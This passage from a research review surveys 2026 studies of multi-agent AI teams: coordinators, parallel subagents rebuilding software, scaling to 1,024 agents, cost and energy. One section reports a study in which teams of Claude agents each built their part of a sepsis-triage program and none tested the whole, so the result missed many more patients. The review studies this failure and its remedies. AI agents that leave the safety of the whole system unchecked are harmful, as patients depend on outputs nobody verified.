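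On average, a central checker removed most of the harm from dividing the work but gave no advantage over a single agent. The separate agents were also a weak baseline, because Kim and colleagues joined the agents' outputs without a vote or any attempt to resolve contradictions.

A coordinator can also slow a team down. When Wang and colleagues had one agent assign all the work and pass on all the findings, the managed teams did worse on three tasks than unmanaged teams, and even than agents working separately. On a task about tracing groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average unmanaged team scored 76.5. The agents could already check their results with a scoring program, so the coordinator probably had few errors left to catch, while its workers still had to wait for it.

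### Building whole programs

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested AI agents on rebuilding large programs, a task that takes hours and has many parts, and so should suit a team better than short tasks do. They compared an agent working alone with a main agent that could start up to 20 subagents. On randomly chosen projects, subagents raised the share of hidden tests that the program passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did at least as well.

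Subagents helped more on hard projects, though much of that gain didn't require a team. The clearest case is a tool for managing database structures, where agents could run the original program and compare its behaviour with their own version's:

| Who rebuilt the tool | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone, told to examine the original program first | 75% |
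| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 88% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with subagents | about 90% |

The older model had stopped checking too early. One extra instruction gave it nearly all the benefit of subagents, and the newer model did most of the checking on its own. Comparing only the first two rows would greatly overstate the importance of teamwork.

Lyu and colleagues found two other ways subagents may help. Each subagent starts with an empty conversation, while an agent in a long session can get stuck making small edits to the same code. Single agents made faster early progress when the researchers periodically restarted them with an empty conversation. Teams also split their code into more files. On one hard project, where the single agent had put nearly everything in one file, the team finished clearly ahead even at equal cost.

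The subagents helped because a single agent is limited in how well it works through a long session, and those limits seem to be easing as models improve. The subagents ran on the same model as the main agent, so they brought no new expertise, and their benefits have little to do with the burden of knowledge.

Teams look better when time matters more than cost. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave between 1 and 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild large programs without internet access. The agents had no coordinator. They claimed parts of the work, tested their changes and merged them into a shared version. The five programs, including the document converter pandoc, were the hardest of the 200 in their benchmark.

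| Agents | Tests passed, average of five projects | Tests passed on pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

Teams kept improving as agents were added, but the gains were small relative to the extra computation. In the same amount of time, 128 agents could use up to 128 times as much computation as one, and they passed about 1.5 times as many tests. A further eightfold increase in the number of agents on pandoc added only four percentage points to the share of tests passed. The later tests are probably harder to pass, so this share understates how much extra work the larger teams did.

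Speed may be a better measure. On pandoc, 8 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 90-minute check, 32 agents by the 60-minute check and 128 agents by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, so speed grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 0.4. That exponent is within the range forecasters use for λ, but it comes from one project, checked every half hour, while λ describes a whole field.

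These results differ from the decline that Wang and colleagues found between 64 and 100 agents, most likely because the tasks were different. A program like pandoc has many parts that different agents can build at once, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents were all trying to improve one solution. Zhan and colleagues also let agents search the full record of what others had found. But they compared larger teams only with smaller ones, so their results don't show whether several separate teams would have done better still.

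Some agents specialised even though they all had the same instructions. With 128 agents, some chose reviewers with relevant experience and returned to them later. With 1,024, several concentrated on merging other agents' code. Unlike human specialists, these agents began with the same knowledge and specialised through what they had read and done in the previous few hours.

Even a large project can run short of separate tasks. Lyu and colleagues cite a report of 16 Claude agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes the same kind of experiment, in which Carlini ran 16 agents in parallel and found that this stopped helping when they all hit the same bug. This is a small-scale example of Trammell's ceiling, since extra agents are of little use when there is only one problem to fix.

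### The best number of agents depends on the measure

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested 1 to 32 agents on eight web development tasks to find the most efficient team size. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, which they treat as the best size, but total token use kept rising as teams grew. For example, if one agent builds a website with 100,000 tokens and eight agents use 20,000 each, tokens per agent fall by 80% but total token use rises by 60%. The larger team is worth the extra cost only if it works faster or produces something better.

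Wu, Liang and Hu also tried a structure modelled on Brooks's surgical team, in which specialists communicate mostly through a coordinator. Its quality and token use were comparable to those of other frameworks, but it was slower. Neither experiment tests Brooks's law about late additions, because they set the number of agents before each run.

Larger teams also use more energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared six models on five software tasks and reports that multi-agent setups used 6.4 times as much energy as setups without agents and took six times as long. Only one of the 66 best trade-offs between accuracy, energy and time involved several agents.

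In most experiments, teams start each task afresh, but real teams learn from one project to the next. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents long sequences of coding, research and database tasks. Their system stored records of past tasks, turned them into reusable procedures and kept track of which agents were good at what. The system improved performance over time, and smaller teams with good memory sometimes beat larger ones.

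If each agent keeps its own memory, a larger team can scatter its experience. Sharing one memory avoids this, but each agent then has to search through more irrelevant material. People face a similar choice between learning something themselves and knowing whom to ask. For agents, this is mostly a design decision, because a developer can copy one agent's memory to all the others.

### When nobody checks the whole

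A team can finish every assigned part and still produce something no member would have accepted working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both targets on the test data.

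A single agent competed against a team made up of a project manager and eight coders, who each built one part of a program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Missing more cases saved money on treatment, so the teams struck a different balance between safety and cost rather than simply being less productive.

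The gap between a team and a single agent on one task poorly predicted the gap on another. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the Mythos Preview team scored 3 points lower on safety than a single agent, while the other four teams scored 12 to 17 points lower.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They had another AI model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the missed patients or tried to fix the problem. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents caught an average of 24 percentage points more cases than teams, and adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to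 4 points.

This supports the explanation, though not as strongly as the drop from 24 points to 4 suggests. Adjusting only for testing and noticing leaves a gap of 17 points. Most of the remaining drop comes from whether an agent tried to fix the problem, which is close to the outcome. The model that labelled the behaviour also had the final results in advance, although it had to quote evidence for each label. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

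Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system. This brought sepsis results back to about the single-agent level, and it worked for most models on the news task.

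Human organisations use similar remedies, but the cause is probably different. A person may fail to act out of embarrassment or because someone else seems likely to step in. The coders mostly stayed within their assigned part, as developers often train agents to do. Srinivasan and colleagues note that an agent that freely went beyond its instructions could also be dangerous.

Differences between the tasks may explain why subagents increased checking in Lyu and colleagues' software experiment, while teams reduced it in the sepsis study. The software agents could compare their work with a program that already behaved correctly. The sepsis coders could each get their own part right and still produce an unsafe program, because the danger appeared only when someone tested all the parts together.

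### Open-ended discovery

The most careful measurements of correlation between agents come from experiments that used small models and questions with known answers. Kim and colleagues tested stronger models, but with a budget of about 4,800 tokens per attempt, which is only a few pages of text. Some of the performance losses they found come directly from splitting that small budget among several agents. The newer experiments run for hours and use far more computation, but they mostly involve software.

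Cost also limits how often researchers can repeat long runs. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) puts a single long run at hundreds to thousands of dollars. Lyu and colleagues, whose extended team runs with GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about $500 each, studied only three projects in that much depth. The results for the largest teams are therefore the least certain, although they matter most for forecasts about huge numbers of AI workers.

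Nearly all of these tasks also came with a goal and a way to score the result. Making a chip's code run faster can require invention, but the agents didn't have to decide that faster code was worth pursuing. Researchers often have to choose the question themselves, and it may be years before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

Wang and colleagues cite the finding that small human teams produce disruptive work while large ones develop existing ideas. Their own results are only superficially similar, because their small teams of agents won by scoring higher on problems that someone else had chosen. The disruption index depends on later citations, which have no equivalent in a 12-hour task. The two results may share a cause, since large groups of people and of agents can both settle on one approach too soon. But separate teams of agents would have an advantage on these tasks even without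 that problem, because a program can score every attempt and keep only the best.
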